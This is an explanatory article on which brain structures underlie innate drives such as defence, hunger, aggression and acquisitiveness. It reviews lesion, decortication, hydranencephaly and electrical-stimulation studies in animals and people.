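# Brain systems behind innate drives: self-preservation, aggression and greed

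## What an innate drive is and where the structures lie

Innate drives are dispositions that make animals, including people, want things they were never taught to want. They lead animals to avoid predators, eat when food has run short, fight rivals and, in some species, gather far more than they can use that day. For about a century, psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to find the brain structures that produce these drives.

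A mouse runs for its nest when a shadow expands overhead. A cat attacks. A hamster fills its burrow with seeds. A person who already has more money than they could spend keeps trying to get more. Which parts of the brain produce these urges? Parts of some of these behaviours roughly fit the common view that such urges are primitive and come from the brainstem, the stalk that joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain. For others, the important structures lie higher up, and it is not obvious that a single inborn drive explains the pursuit of money.

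### What counts as an innate drive

An innate drive is a disposition to seek or avoid something that an animal develops without having to learn it, though learning may shape how the animal expresses it. Mice provide a clear example. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put laboratory mice one at a time into a box with a monitor for a ceiling and an opaque nest in one corner. After ten minutes, a black disc appeared overhead and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle in a quarter of a second. The first time they saw the disc, most of the ten mice fled to the nest, three of them before it had finished growing, and the others froze. A white disc, a shrinking disc or a patch that only darkened produced no flight within a second, and the black disc produced no escapes when it came from below.

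Learning still plays a part, since the mice ran to the nest, whose position they could only have learned in the preceding ten minutes. Housing also mattered, since mice kept at Harvard fled every time and never froze, whereas mice kept at Caltech did both. "Innate" therefore describes the link between an expanding dark shape and danger, not every detail of what the animal then does.

Yilmaz and Meister also call the response an "essential reflex", as fast and reliable as the narrowing of the pupil in light. The border between reflex and drive is not sharp, but roughly, a reflex ties a stimulus to a fixed movement, while a drive fixes the outcome and leaves the movement open. Researchers make this distinction within feeding, as Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider (2013) explain in *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior*. In the appetitive phase, an animal does whatever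 brings it to food, such as foraging, carrying and hoarding. In the consummatory phase, it chews and swallows, much the same way each time. A rat can swallow sugar water dripped onto its tongue by reflex, but finding a new route to the sugar water shows that it wants it. The mouse's dash to the nest falls somewhere between a reflex and a drive.

A learned habit can look as automatic as an innate response, but it forms through repeated reinforcement, which builds a connection between a situation and a movement. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes the result as a kind of acquired reflex. For example, someone with a habit of opening the refrigerator on entering the kitchen does so whether or not they are hungry.

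An instrumental goal is something a person or animal seeks because it helps to reach another goal. For example, people may pursue money hard all their lives without an inborn drive for money itself, because it buys food, safety and status. Strong and lasting pursuit of something is therefore weak evidence of an inborn drive for it.

Joseph LeDoux, whose work on rats helped make the amygdala famous as a "fear centre", now rejects that description. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, proposes that information about a threat takes two routes, one to the amygdala, which controls behaviour and bodily responses, and another to circuits in the cortex that assemble the feeling. He would use "fear" only for the feeling and call the circuits that control the reactions "defensive survival circuits". Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, disputes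 much of this, since he thinks that emotions can exist without being felt and that animals have them too, but he agrees that the feeling and the reaction need separate names. In one experiment he describes, thirsty volunteers saw happy faces flashed too briefly to notice. Their mood ratings did not change, but they poured and drank more of a fruit drink than after neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. If motivation can shift without any reported change in feeling, it makes sense to define a drive by its effect on behaviour and leave open what the animal feels.

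For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought of a drive as an unpleasant state that pushes an animal to act until food or water relieves it. Berridge collects the evidence against this view. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual amounts and became obese. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk was delivered straight into their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could taste it. He argues that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive. The definition of an innate drive above fits either view.

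### Why self-preservation is several drives, and greed is not hunger

In the brain, self-preservation is a family of drives: escape, defence, avoidance of pain, hunger, thirst and the urge to breathe. Silva, Gross and Gräff (2016), in *The neural circuits of innate fear*, conclude from work on rodents that predators, aggressive members of the same species and painful stimuli engage largely separate pathways. Signs of a predator activate one group of nuclei in the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates bodily needs and many social behaviours. Signs of a rival activate another group there. Both groups act through the upper part of the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that organises defence. A shock to the foot mostly bypasses these hypothalamic groups and acts through the amygdala on a lower part of the periaqueductal gray. The predator pathway is by far the best studied, and researchers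 still disagree about whether pain alone sets off innate fear or chiefly teaches animals what to fear. *Human threat circuits* reports brain scans in which people also showed distinct activity in the amygdala and hypothalamus for the three kinds of threat.

These drives can conflict. Wild Syrian hamsters avoid predators by staying underground and come out to forage for only about 90 minutes a day, according to *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior*. Under acute stress, hormones suppress feeding while the animal fights or flees, and appetite returns once the danger is over. None of these drives is directed at survival itself. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape, and a hamster looks for food. Evolution kept these circuits because animals that behave this way live longer, but the mouse needs no idea of its own death in order to run. An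 explicit wish to go on existing is different from these drives and would have to come from another source.

Acquisitiveness is the tendency to gather and keep things beyond immediate use. Its simplest form is storing food, which can increase without an increase in eating. After a fast, rats and mice eat more, while Siberian hamsters eat about as much as before but hoard much more. Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues think people resemble the hamsters in this respect, since shoppers bring home more food the longer they have gone without a meal. The hamsters' hoarding is still tied to bodily need, because it increases after fasting and in response to ghrelin, a hormone that rises when food is short.

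Greed is the form of acquisitiveness in which no amount is enough. *The Founder* traces the word to a Gothic word for hunger, though greed, unlike hunger, does not end when one gets what one wants. Psychologists now broadly agree that greed involves an excessive or insatiable desire for more, but *Greed: What Is It Good for?* notes that they still disagree about whether it also includes harming others or wanting to keep what one has. Greed also has no fixed object. *Hungry Ghosts Eat Casino Chips* defines the greedy disposition as dissatisfaction with one's present state plus an insatiable desire for more of anything one values, such as money, power, sex or food. A hamster storing seeds does not show this open-ended desire.

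Gathering more than one can use is not necessarily greed, either. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013) describes an experiment by the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues, in which volunteers could listen to pleasant music or interrupt it with an ugly noise to earn chocolates. They knew they could not take leftovers home, so they had no reason to save. Those who needed only 20 button presses per chocolate still earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3. In a second experiment, with jokes as the reward, volunteers earned 11.3 on average when left alone, but only 6.9 when the researchers first asked them how many they wanted; the ideal number was 6.6. Hsee calls the behaviour mindless accumulation, and the second result supports him, because people with an insatiable desire should not stop earlier just because they were asked how much they wanted.

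### From the medulla to the cortex

The brainstem has three parts. The lowest, the medulla, continues the spinal cord. Cell groups there monitor and regulate food intake, breathing and the heart. According to *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, these groups are often closer to the body's sensors and organs than the hypothalamus is. The pons, just above the medulla, contains the parabrachial nucleus, which passes pain signals up to the hypothalamus and amygdala.

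The third part, the midbrain, contains several structures that matter for drives. The superior colliculus, on its roof, receives input directly from the eyes, and damage to it impairs rodents' defensive reactions to sudden movement overhead. The periaqueductal gray (PAG) lies deeper and surrounds a narrow channel of fluid. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* (Henderson, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of long columns with different effects. When researchers injected an excitatory chemical into the front of the lateral column in freely moving rats, the rats faced a threat and backed away from it. Injections further back in the same column made them flee. Exciting the ventrolateral column made the animals quiet and unresponsive and lowered their heart rate and blood pressure. The midbrain also holds most of the dopamine cells that matter for motivation, and these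 send long fibres into the forebrain.

The forebrain begins with the hypothalamus, just above the midbrain. Some of its cells respond to the temperature or saltiness of the blood and help to correct it; others regulate feeding, sex, parental care and aggression. The amygdala, a group of nuclei in the temporal lobe, links stimuli to threat and reward. The striatum lies deep in each hemisphere, and its lower part, the nucleus accumbens, is a main target of the dopamine cells. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats lost all motivation to eat, but their faces still reacted normally to a sweet taste. It would be arbitrary to assign that motivation either to the midbrain, where the cells lie, or to the forebrain, where they release much of their dopamine. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet that covers these structures, and people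 depend on it for planning and for abstract ideas such as money.

The hypothalamus belongs to the forebrain. The term "subcortical" can obscure this because it covers everything below the cortex, including the amygdala, striatum, hypothalamus and brainstem. If a cat still attacks after surgeons remove its cortex, the attack is subcortical, but the hypothalamus is still in place, so the attack can't yet be attributed to the brainstem. Some authors group the hypothalamus loosely with the brainstem, and popular labels such as the "reptilian" layer of the triune brain or the engineer Jeff Hawkins's "old brain" don't match the anatomical divisions either.

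As far as anyone knows, even a mouse's response to a looming disc does not rely on a purely brainstem circuit. One route runs from the colliculus through the thalamus, a forebrain relay, to the amygdala. Another goes first to a small midbrain nucleus, but *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* notes that it also continues to the amygdala. Silva and colleagues suggest that this second route may serve fast escape while the thalamic route serves freezing.

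### What an experiment can show

Researchers record from or scan a brain structure to test whether its activity accompanies a behaviour. They remove or silence the structure to test whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and stimulate it to test whether its activity is sufficient to cause the behaviour.

The weakest finding is that a region's activity accompanies a state such as fear. A region that is active in brain scans whenever people are afraid might also respond to surprise or a pounding heart, so its activity alone does not show that someone is afraid. Bernard (2020) uses the mistake of assuming that it does as a standard example of fallacy in neuroscience.

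Tests of necessity and sufficiency are more informative, but they show less than those words suggest. In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay discusses a brainstem structure that researchers called necessary and sufficient for mouse cries. A mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords to cry, so activity in that structure is sufficient only if the other parts needed for crying work too. Backup systems can also make a structure look less important than it normally is. Stimulating certain cells in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus makes mice eat, but Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues report that destroying the nucleus soon after birth does not disrupt feeding. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *“Necessary and sufficient” in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that the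 phrase misapplies formal logic, and they prefer "indispensable" and "inducing". Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*, reply that biologists use it as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment. That seems a fair defence, provided readers also understand it as shorthand.

A structure can pass both tests without being where a drive originates. For example, an electric current through the nerve to the front of the thigh makes the leg kick, and cutting that nerve leaves the person unable to kick. Yet the wish to kick a ball does not come from the nerve.

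The PAG is a harder case of the same problem. Stimulating it evokes defensive behaviour even after damage to the higher defence areas, and destroying it abolishes the effect of stimulating those areas. These results show that the PAG is downstream of the higher areas. Henderson and colleagues conclude that it is the core defensive circuit and that higher regions modulate it, but a final relay would produce the same results, as the nerve does. Stimulating the higher areas is no easier to interpret, because a current in the hypothalamus may evoke the behaviour only by activating the PAG.

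To tell whether a structure is the source of a drive or only a relay, researchers need to know what normally activates it and whether the animal will search or work for the outcome or only perform the final act. For example, after surgeons disconnect a rat's brainstem from its forebrain, the rat still adjusts how much it swallows of food placed in its mouth, but it no longer looks for food.

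## Animals and people without a cerebral cortex

Removing brain tissue is one of the oldest ways to find out which structures a drive depends on. But when a behaviour disappears after surgery, the drive may still be intact, because the operation may have damaged only the animal's senses or muscle control.

Decortication removes the cerebral cortex and leaves most of the structures beneath it, including the hypothalamus, amygdala and striatum. Decerebration disconnects the brainstem from the whole forebrain, though authors sometimes call decorticated animals "decerebrate" too.

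### Sham rage

The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed the cortex of dogs in the late nineteenth century, and others later did the same to cats. The animals became abnormally aggressive. *Cost-benefit analysis* (Hillman, 2013) reports that they sometimes raged when merely handled and sometimes with no visible cause.

In the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon and his colleague Britton studied this rage in cats. *The Mechanism of Emotional Disturbance of Bodily Functions* (Cannon, 1928) describes how they removed the cortex, left almost all the grey matter at the base of the brain intact, and watched the animals come round under restraint. The cats lashed their tails, arched their backs, clawed, snarled and tried to bite. Their hair stood up, their hearts raced, and their blood sugar rose to as much as five times its normal level. This could go on for two or three hours.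 Cannon, who believed that a cat without a cortex could feel nothing, called it "a sort of sham rage".

Cannon concluded that the brain structures that produce rage lie below the cortex, which normally restrains them. He saw a similar release in surgical patients early in anaesthesia, when the drug has already depressed the cortex. A patient at this stage may sob, laugh or struggle violently, and later report having been unaware of it.

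Hillman interprets the animal results differently. Decorticate animals raged more often in response to a stimulus than spontaneously, and when they raged spontaneously, they often attacked nothing in particular or themselves. She therefore doubts that the lower structures generate a constant urge to fight that the cortex must suppress. She thinks the cortex helps judge which events call for an attack, so without it a harmless touch can provoke one.

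Cannon's results fit this fairly well. He attributed the cats' rage to the restraint, so the rage may not have arisen by itself, even when it lasted three hours. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, sham rage faded quickly once the stimulus stopped. On either interpretation, a cat can produce the whole display without a cortex, including the extended claws and raised blood sugar. Other emotional displays also survive. Cannon cites the Russian neurologist Bechterev, who reported that cats without cerebral hemispheres may purr when petted, and that dogs without them may wag their tails.

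### Rats that eat, fight and mate without a cortex

Cannon and Britton watched their cats in the first hours after surgery, but decorticate animals that have time to recover do much more than rage. Most of the evidence comes from rats, and the neuropsychologist Ian Whishaw reviewed it in 1990. Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) draws on that review to report that a casual observer would not notice anything wrong with these rats in an ordinary cage. They climb, groom, swim, play, eat, defend themselves and sleep in normal postures. Both sexes mate successfully with normal partners, although parts of the mating sequence are missing or go wrong. Females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise pups to maturity.

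They can also learn. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment by the psychologist David Oakley, who trained rats to choose between two doors to get food. Rats that had lost 98.8% of their neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex, needed no more trials than intact rats to complete the preliminary training, in which both doors were plain. Merker adds that decorticate rats learn as readily as intact ones on a number of tests. This is good evidence of a drive, because a rat that learns to run to a door for food is doing more than chewing what touches its tongue.

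Removing the cortex does impair rats, but the impairments are oddly varied. An online essay, *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, lists poor control of the tongue and jaws, odd postures during grooming, worse maternal care, trouble reasoning about locations and no food hoarding. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) adds that the rats often do things at the wrong time or in the wrong place. It is sometimes unclear whether the rats have lost a motive or only a skill. For example, decorticate rats quickly learn to avoid an object that gives them shocks, but they do not bury it in sawdust as intact rats do. Whishaw suspected that they were too clumsy to bury it.

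In rats, the drives to eat, mate and defend themselves do not depend on the cortex. They may still depend on other parts of the forebrain. Merker, citing Whishaw, attributes some of the behavior that survives without a cortex to the basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

### Cutting below the cortex

Philip Bard, who worked with Cannon, removed the cortex of cats under ether, along with varying amounts of the tissue beneath it, to find the point at which sham rage disappeared. Cannon reports that the rage survived the loss of both hemispheres, the striatum and the front half of the diencephalon, which is the part of the forebrain that contains the thalamus and hypothalamus. When Bard also removed the back half, the spontaneous rage stopped at once. Further tests narrowed the critical area to a small region in the lower part of that half.

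Cannon called the region the subthalamus and, more loosely, the "optic thalamus". Later accounts place it in the posterior hypothalamus. The amygdala and striatum lie inside the hemispheres, so Bard's cuts also suggest that a cat can produce the display of rage without either.

Bard's cats lost their spontaneous rage, but an animal reduced to its brainstem may still respond when provoked. The loss therefore doesn't prove that the hypothalamus generates rage and the brainstem merely carries it out. Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, tested such animals long after surgery. They compared 12 intact rats with 10 decerebrate rats and 10 "thalamic" rats, which kept the thalamus but had lost everything above and in front of it. The decerebrate rats did nothing except groom when left alone, but they ran, jumped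 and climbed with good coordination when the researchers pinched their tails, handled them or squirted water on their fur. They were also easier to provoke into attacking than either of the other groups.

A rat's brainstem can organise flight and attack without the hypothalamus, but it seems to need an external stimulus. This can be as slight as a splash of water, which would not normally make an intact rat run and climb.

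Henderson and colleagues also conclude that animals can produce integrated defensive behaviour with no input from above the brainstem. They report that damage to the hypothalamus does not impair spontaneous defence, which is hard to reconcile with Bard's result. The findings may differ because Bard's lowest cut removed the whole diencephalon from animals that had already lost their hemispheres, whereas a lesion confined to the hypothalamus leaves the amygdala and cortex with other routes to the midbrain.

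### Swallowing without seeking

Hunger shows more clearly what a brainstem can do alone. Decerebrate rats do not eat or drink on their own. Grill (2014), in *Oral-Facial Reactivity to Gustatory Stimuli*, recalls that because these rats no longer sought or approached food, measuring how much they ate would not have shown how they reacted to it. He and Ralph Norgren therefore ran a tube into the front of each rat's mouth, delivered tiny amounts of liquid and studied the rat's face on videotape, frame by frame. Both intact and decerebrate rats licked rhythmically and swallowed when they tasted sugar, and used quite different movements to get rid of bitter quinine.

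Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, found that decerebrate rats, like intact rats, refused a taste when sated and swallowed it when deprived of food. When the researchers repeatedly paired a new taste with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, intact rats learned to reject the taste but decerebrate rats kept swallowing it.

Decerebrate rats accept food when deprived and refuse it when full, but later experiments suggest that they show only part of the normal response to food deprivation. Grill and Kaplan (2002), in *The Neuroanatomical Axis for Control of Energy Balance*, report that these rats respond to tastes and to signals from the gut but, unlike intact rats, do not overeat after going without food. According to a summary of Grill's research on Grantome, a database of research grants, the rats respond to an emptied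 gut but not to the metabolic signs of deprivation. This could reconcile the 2002 finding with the 1978 result, because the rats would accept food again once the last meal had left the gut but would not make up for the meals they had missed.

The lower brainstem, however, can evidently respond to at least one kind of energy shortage without the forebrain. A drug that stops cells from using glucose makes decerebrate rats swallow more than twice their usual amount of milk, nearly as large an increase as in intact rats. A drug that interferes with fat burning raises intake only in rats whose forebrain is still connected.

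*Lack of ingestive compensation to osmotic stimuli in chronic decerebrate rats* (1981) reports a similar result for thirst. Researchers dripped water into the rats' mouths, 50 microlitres at a time, until the rats let it run out. An injection of concentrated salt, which normally makes a rat drink more, did not increase the amount the decerebrate rats drank.

These rats can eat and can stop eating, but they show little sign of being driven to seek food. Grill and Norgren's other tests help rule out an inability to move as the explanation, since the rats groomed spontaneously, kept their fur in order and ran when pinched. Lack of food, however, did not prompt them to move. Some of the deficit might still be sensory, because smell enters the brain through the forebrain and a decerebrate rat cannot smell its food. Goltz's frogs suggest that a sensory deficit is not the whole explanation. Key,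 Zalucki and Brown (2021) recount in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that after Goltz removed the forebrain, the frogs sat motionless for long periods and ignored prey in front of them even when starved, and he had to feed them by force.

The missing drive is hard to attribute to the next structure up, because thalamic rats did not eat or drink either. They climbed their cages and examined objects with their snouts much as intact rats do, but they rejected even sugar as if it were quinine. Decorticate rats do feed themselves, so the difference probably depends on structures that they keep and thalamic rats lose, such as the striatum and the amygdala. Grill concludes more cautiously that higher structures can influence whether the brainstem accepts or rejects a taste, and he leaves open which neurons do this.

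### Children with hydranencephaly

Nobody can do these experiments on people, but children with a rare condition called hydranencephaly have a similar loss of cortex. Most of their cerebral hemispheres are missing at birth, often because a stroke in the womb has destroyed them, and fluid fills the space inside a skull of normal shape. They may seem healthy at first, but seizures, stiff limbs and other problems usually follow in the first year. Many die young, though with good care some live for years or even decades.

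Doctors routinely classify these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues examined four of them at home in the 1990s and judged all four to be conscious. Merker, a neuroscientist, joined an internet group for families of such children, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and spent a week with five of the families in October 2004. The children he met were between ten months and five years old. They smiled and laughed, and they cried or arched their backs when they disliked something. They responded differently to familiar people than to strangers, and preferred particular toys or tunes. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or worked a switch that turned on a favourite toy.

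The kicking and switch use matter most for understanding drives, because a child who works a switch to start a toy is acting to bring about an outcome. The decerebrate rats never acted to get food.

Merker takes these children as evidence for a broader theory. At any moment an animal has to decide what to attend to, what to do and which need comes first, and each decision depends on the others. He argues that a system running from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the diencephalon combines them, and that consciousness arises there. Breathing, one of his examples, normally runs without awareness, but if something blocks the airway, the animal has to act, and a powerful feeling of suffocation takes over. In his theory, the cortex supplies the system with richer information.

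The idea goes back to the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper. Penfield removed large pieces of cortex from epileptic patients under local anaesthetic, and the patients stayed conscious and kept talking throughout. By 1954 the two men could draw on about 750 operations.

Merker uses "brainstem" unusually broadly. A note to his article defines it as the diencephalon and everything below, so it includes the hypothalamus. His proposal is therefore compatible with Bard's result, and it does not show that the midbrain, pons and medulla are enough on their own. The closest thing to a test of that is the case of a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She had no nervous tissue above the thalamus, and her thalamus did not work, yet she smiled in the ordinary human way. But a smile is a fixed expression, more like the decerebrate rat's licking than like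 operating a switch.

### Disputes over what the children show

Merker accepts that the loss of cortex in hydranencephaly is seldom complete. Remnants often survive at the back of the brain, on its underside and along the midline. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (2023) discusses a scan showing a surviving part of the frontal lobe that might account for awareness, although the review finds it increasingly plausible that awareness does not depend on the cortex alone. Key and colleagues are more critical, objecting that Merker recorded his impressions of five children but did not analyse scans of their brains or test their responses quantitatively.

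Merker replies that spared tissue is often scarred or disconnected. He also notes that the children generally hear better than they see, even though some visual cortex commonly survives and auditory cortex rarely does. This is a good argument that they can respond to sounds without auditory cortex. It is less useful for judging the role of a frontal remnant, which might still contribute to a child's fondness for a particular tune. Only scans and behavioural tests of the same children could settle this question.

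Key and colleagues also suspect that a brain damaged this early reorganises itself, with the surviving parts taking on work they would not normally do. Massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically leaves an adult in a vegetative state, which gives this idea some support. Merker thinks such damage also disrupts brainstem mechanisms that had come to rely on input from the cortex. He sees no need to assume reorganisation, since animals without a cortex behave much as the children do. Whishaw and his colleague Bryan Kolb found in 1981 that rats had comparable deficits whether they lost the cortex in infancy or in adulthood, which partly supports Merker's view.

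But rats may be a poor guide to people here. Unlike an adult person, an adult rat recovers from decortication well enough to feed itself and mate. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* suggests that in the line leading to humans, the cortex gradually took over work that the midbrain still does in rats. Vision is the clearest example. The superior colliculus handles much of it in fish, while in people, as Key and colleagues note, damage to the primary visual cortex causes blindness. If motivation changed in the same way, the rat experiments would overstate what a human brain can do without its cortex. The children are some evidence that motivation did not change completely.

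Researchers have long disagreed about whether any of this behaviour involves experience. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Eduard Pflüger saw a headless frog tuck its paw under its belly and crouch, and concluded that it was afraid. Goltz thought that nobody could infer a feeling from a movement. In a commentary published with Merker's article, the psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt similarly argues that the children's smiles and cries might be automatic patterns that suitable events set off. He cites blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. Morin (2007), in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness*, makes the milder objection that Merker's definition of consciousness leaves out self-reflection, which nothing the children or the rats do seems to require.

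Researchers still disagree about whether feeling requires a cortex, and the answer affects medical care. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) again locates the origin of feeling below the cortex, and infers that fetuses and newborns probably need pain relief during invasive procedures. Merker reports that parents of children with hydranencephaly often surprise doctors by requesting it for them. The disagreement matters less for locating drives, because both sides can place them below the cortex. Behrendt denies that the children's behaviour proves they feel anything, but he agrees with Merker that the hypothalamus and midbrain rank above the cortex in controlling behaviour.

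## Behaviour and feeling produced by electrical stimulation

Researchers use electrodes to test whether activity at one spot in an otherwise intact brain is enough to start a behaviour. A surgeon passes a fine wire, insulated except at its tip, through a hole in the skull and fixes it to the bone. Once the animal has recovered, researchers send a weak current through the wire while the animal moves freely. Later they slice the brain to see where the tip was.

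The main weakness of the method is that current excites passing nerve fibres as well as the cells around the electrode's tip. An electrode in the hypothalamus may therefore evoke an attack by exciting fibres that run from the amygdala to the midbrain. The current also spreads. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, estimated that his electrodes fired cells at least half a millimetre away, which in a rat's hypothalamus is far enough to reach cells with different functions.

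Unlike electrical stimulation, some injected chemicals excite cell bodies but not passing fibres. The PAG map that Henderson and colleagues describe relies on such injections, so it is better evidence about local cells than the older maps made with electrical stimulation.

### Defensive rage and quiet attack

In the 1930s Stephen Ranson stimulated the hypothalamus of anaesthetised animals. The Swiss physiologist Walter Hess did the same in awake animals and, according to the Columbia University slides, found that different parts of the hypothalamus produced different reactions, each resembling a particular emotion. Stimulating the lateral part produced signs of anger, including a rise in blood pressure. *The Subcortical Center of the Affective Defense Reaction* (Hess and Brügger, 1981), an English version of work from 1943, named the cat's reaction and placed its centre below the cortex.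 Hess's cats still had their cortex, unlike Cannon's, so a cat can produce this kind of display with its cortex intact.

Stimulation can evoke attacks that don't look like rage. Davis and Montag (2019), in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, describe how the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, then a doctoral student, produced two kinds of attack in rats. In "affective attack", the rat attacked another rat. In "quiet-bite" attack, it bit a mouse, as a predator would. The rats would work to turn off the current that produced affective attack and to get more of the current that produced quiet biting. Panksepp later attributed quiet biting to the system that makes animals explore and search for food.

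This is good evidence that aggression is more than one drive, though the rats may have disliked the current that produced affective attack because it also excited a neighbouring pathway.

### What the order of dependence shows

Electrical stimulation of the amygdala, the hypothalamus or the PAG can evoke defensive rage in cats. To find out how these structures depend on one another, Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger (1962) combined stimulation with damage in *Organization of the subcortical system governing defence and flight reactions*. According to Davis and Montag's summary, damage to either the hypothalamus or the PAG abolished rage evoked from the amygdala. Rage evoked from the hypothalamus survived damage to the amygdala but not to the PAG. Rage evoked from the PAG survived damage to both the amygdala and the hypothalamus.

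The simplest explanation is that the signals run down from the amygdala through the hypothalamus to the PAG, as Adams concludes in *Brain Mechanisms for Offense, Defense, and Submission*. In *A molecularly distinct cell type in the midbrain regulates intermale aggression behaviors*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) go a little further and infer that the PAG has an independent role in producing aggressive responses.

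The PAG seems to be more than a final relay. Stimulating it produces a coordinated pattern of posture, cries and changes in heart rate. It also contributes to defence against real threats. After small lesions in what Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger called the "hissing zone" of the PAG, cats confronted with a dog no longer hissed or attacked. The small size of the lesions matters because animals that lose the whole PAG show almost no spontaneous activity of any kind, so their failure to hiss would be weak evidence about defence.

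Davis and Montag rank the structures by importance, with the PAG first and the amygdala last. That ranking is reasonable for producing the display, but it doesn't show that the PAG matters most for recognising a dog as dangerous, because an electrode bypasses recognition. Adams notes that damage to the forebrain pathway does not abolish defence, and suggests that other stimuli reach the midbrain through the hindbrain. This would explain why Grill and Norgren's decerebrate rats still attacked when provoked. A pinch could reach the midbrain by this route, whereas the sight of a rival might need the forebrain.

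### Rats that stimulate their own brains

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to receive electrical current in certain parts of their brains. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the discovery with changing how scientists understood motivation and reward. The finding counted against the older view that reward is relief from an unpleasant state, because these rats were seeking extra stimulation.

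In Olds's standard test, a rat that stepped on a pedal received up to half a second of current. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and no more than about five times an hour after that. With an electrode in a rewarding place, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour. Rates often reached 5,000 an hour with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus and went as high as 7,000 in part of the midbrain. Rates tended to fall as Olds moved the electrodes forward, towards the cortex.

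Olds worried that the rats in a small box might be pressing out of some compulsion, so he tried other tests. In a maze, rats ran to a pedal at the far end, and over four days the average time for the first run of the day fell from more than 100 seconds to 12. They had received no current earlier that day, so they must have remembered where to get it. In another box, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate.

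Olds thought that the rate of pressing depended on how many "reward" cells surrounded the electrode tip, but a dense bundle of fibres would produce the same effect. One such bundle, the medial forebrain bundle, runs between the midbrain and the forebrain through the lateral hypothalamus, where stimulation also makes rats press eagerly. The high rates in the midbrain may therefore come from exciting fibres whose cells lie elsewhere, so they don't show that reward originates in the brainstem.

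The stimulation was sometimes unpleasant as well as pleasant. Ellman, Ackermann and colleagues (1975) found that rats pressed to receive current in both the upper brainstem and the hypothalamus, but current at the same sites also reliably made them escape.

The reward at some sites seemed to be tied to particular drives. Rats pressed faster at certain sites when hungry, and castrated males pressed faster at others after an injection of testosterone. Olds compared the two effects in 16 animals and found that at sites where one raised the rate, the other tended to lower it.

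In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, Margules and Olds (1962) then studied electrodes that made rats eat. Every rat that ate when stimulated also stimulated itself at a high rate, and going without food often raised the rate further. This is puzzling if hunger is unpleasant, because a well-fed rat would be working to make itself hungry. In 1958 Olds had offered a few possible explanations. The current might reach neighbouring but separate hunger and reward cells, or the urge to eat might itself be rewarding, much as sexual arousal is. Berridge's view that hunger works mainly by making food attractive fits the second idea, although wanting something and liking it may be separate processes.

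Chisholm (1971), in *Electrically elicited behavior in the rat*, tested rats that ate, drank or gnawed wood when stimulated. The rats pressed a bar more often to get three seconds of current when the food, water or wood was present than when it was absent. So part of the reward came from carrying out the act the current provoked.

### One electrode, several behaviours

Early evidence did not settle whether electrical stimulation that makes an animal eat produces hunger or only chewing. In 1943, Brügger made cats eat by stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, and most of them ate inedible things as well as food.

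Chisholm reviews a much stronger case for hunger, made by the psychologist Neal Miller and his colleagues. When Miller stimulated rats that were full but slightly thirsty, they left a drinking tube and did what they had earlier learned to do to get food. Stimulated rats also learned new routes through a maze for food. Raising the current, like lengthening a fast, made rats tolerate more bitter quinine in their milk. Perhaps most convincingly, well-fed rats learned under stimulation which of several bars delivered food, and pressed the correct bar when they were later hungry from 48 hours without eating.

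Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1968), in *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus*, challenged this interpretation. They put food pellets, a water bottle and a wooden wedge in the test chamber and stimulated the rat until the current reliably produced one behaviour, such as drinking. Then they removed the object the rat had been using and continued the stimulation with the same electrode and current. Over time the rat began to do something else, such as eat or gnaw the wood, just as consistently as before. This change is hard to explain if the electrode had activated a circuit specific to thirst.

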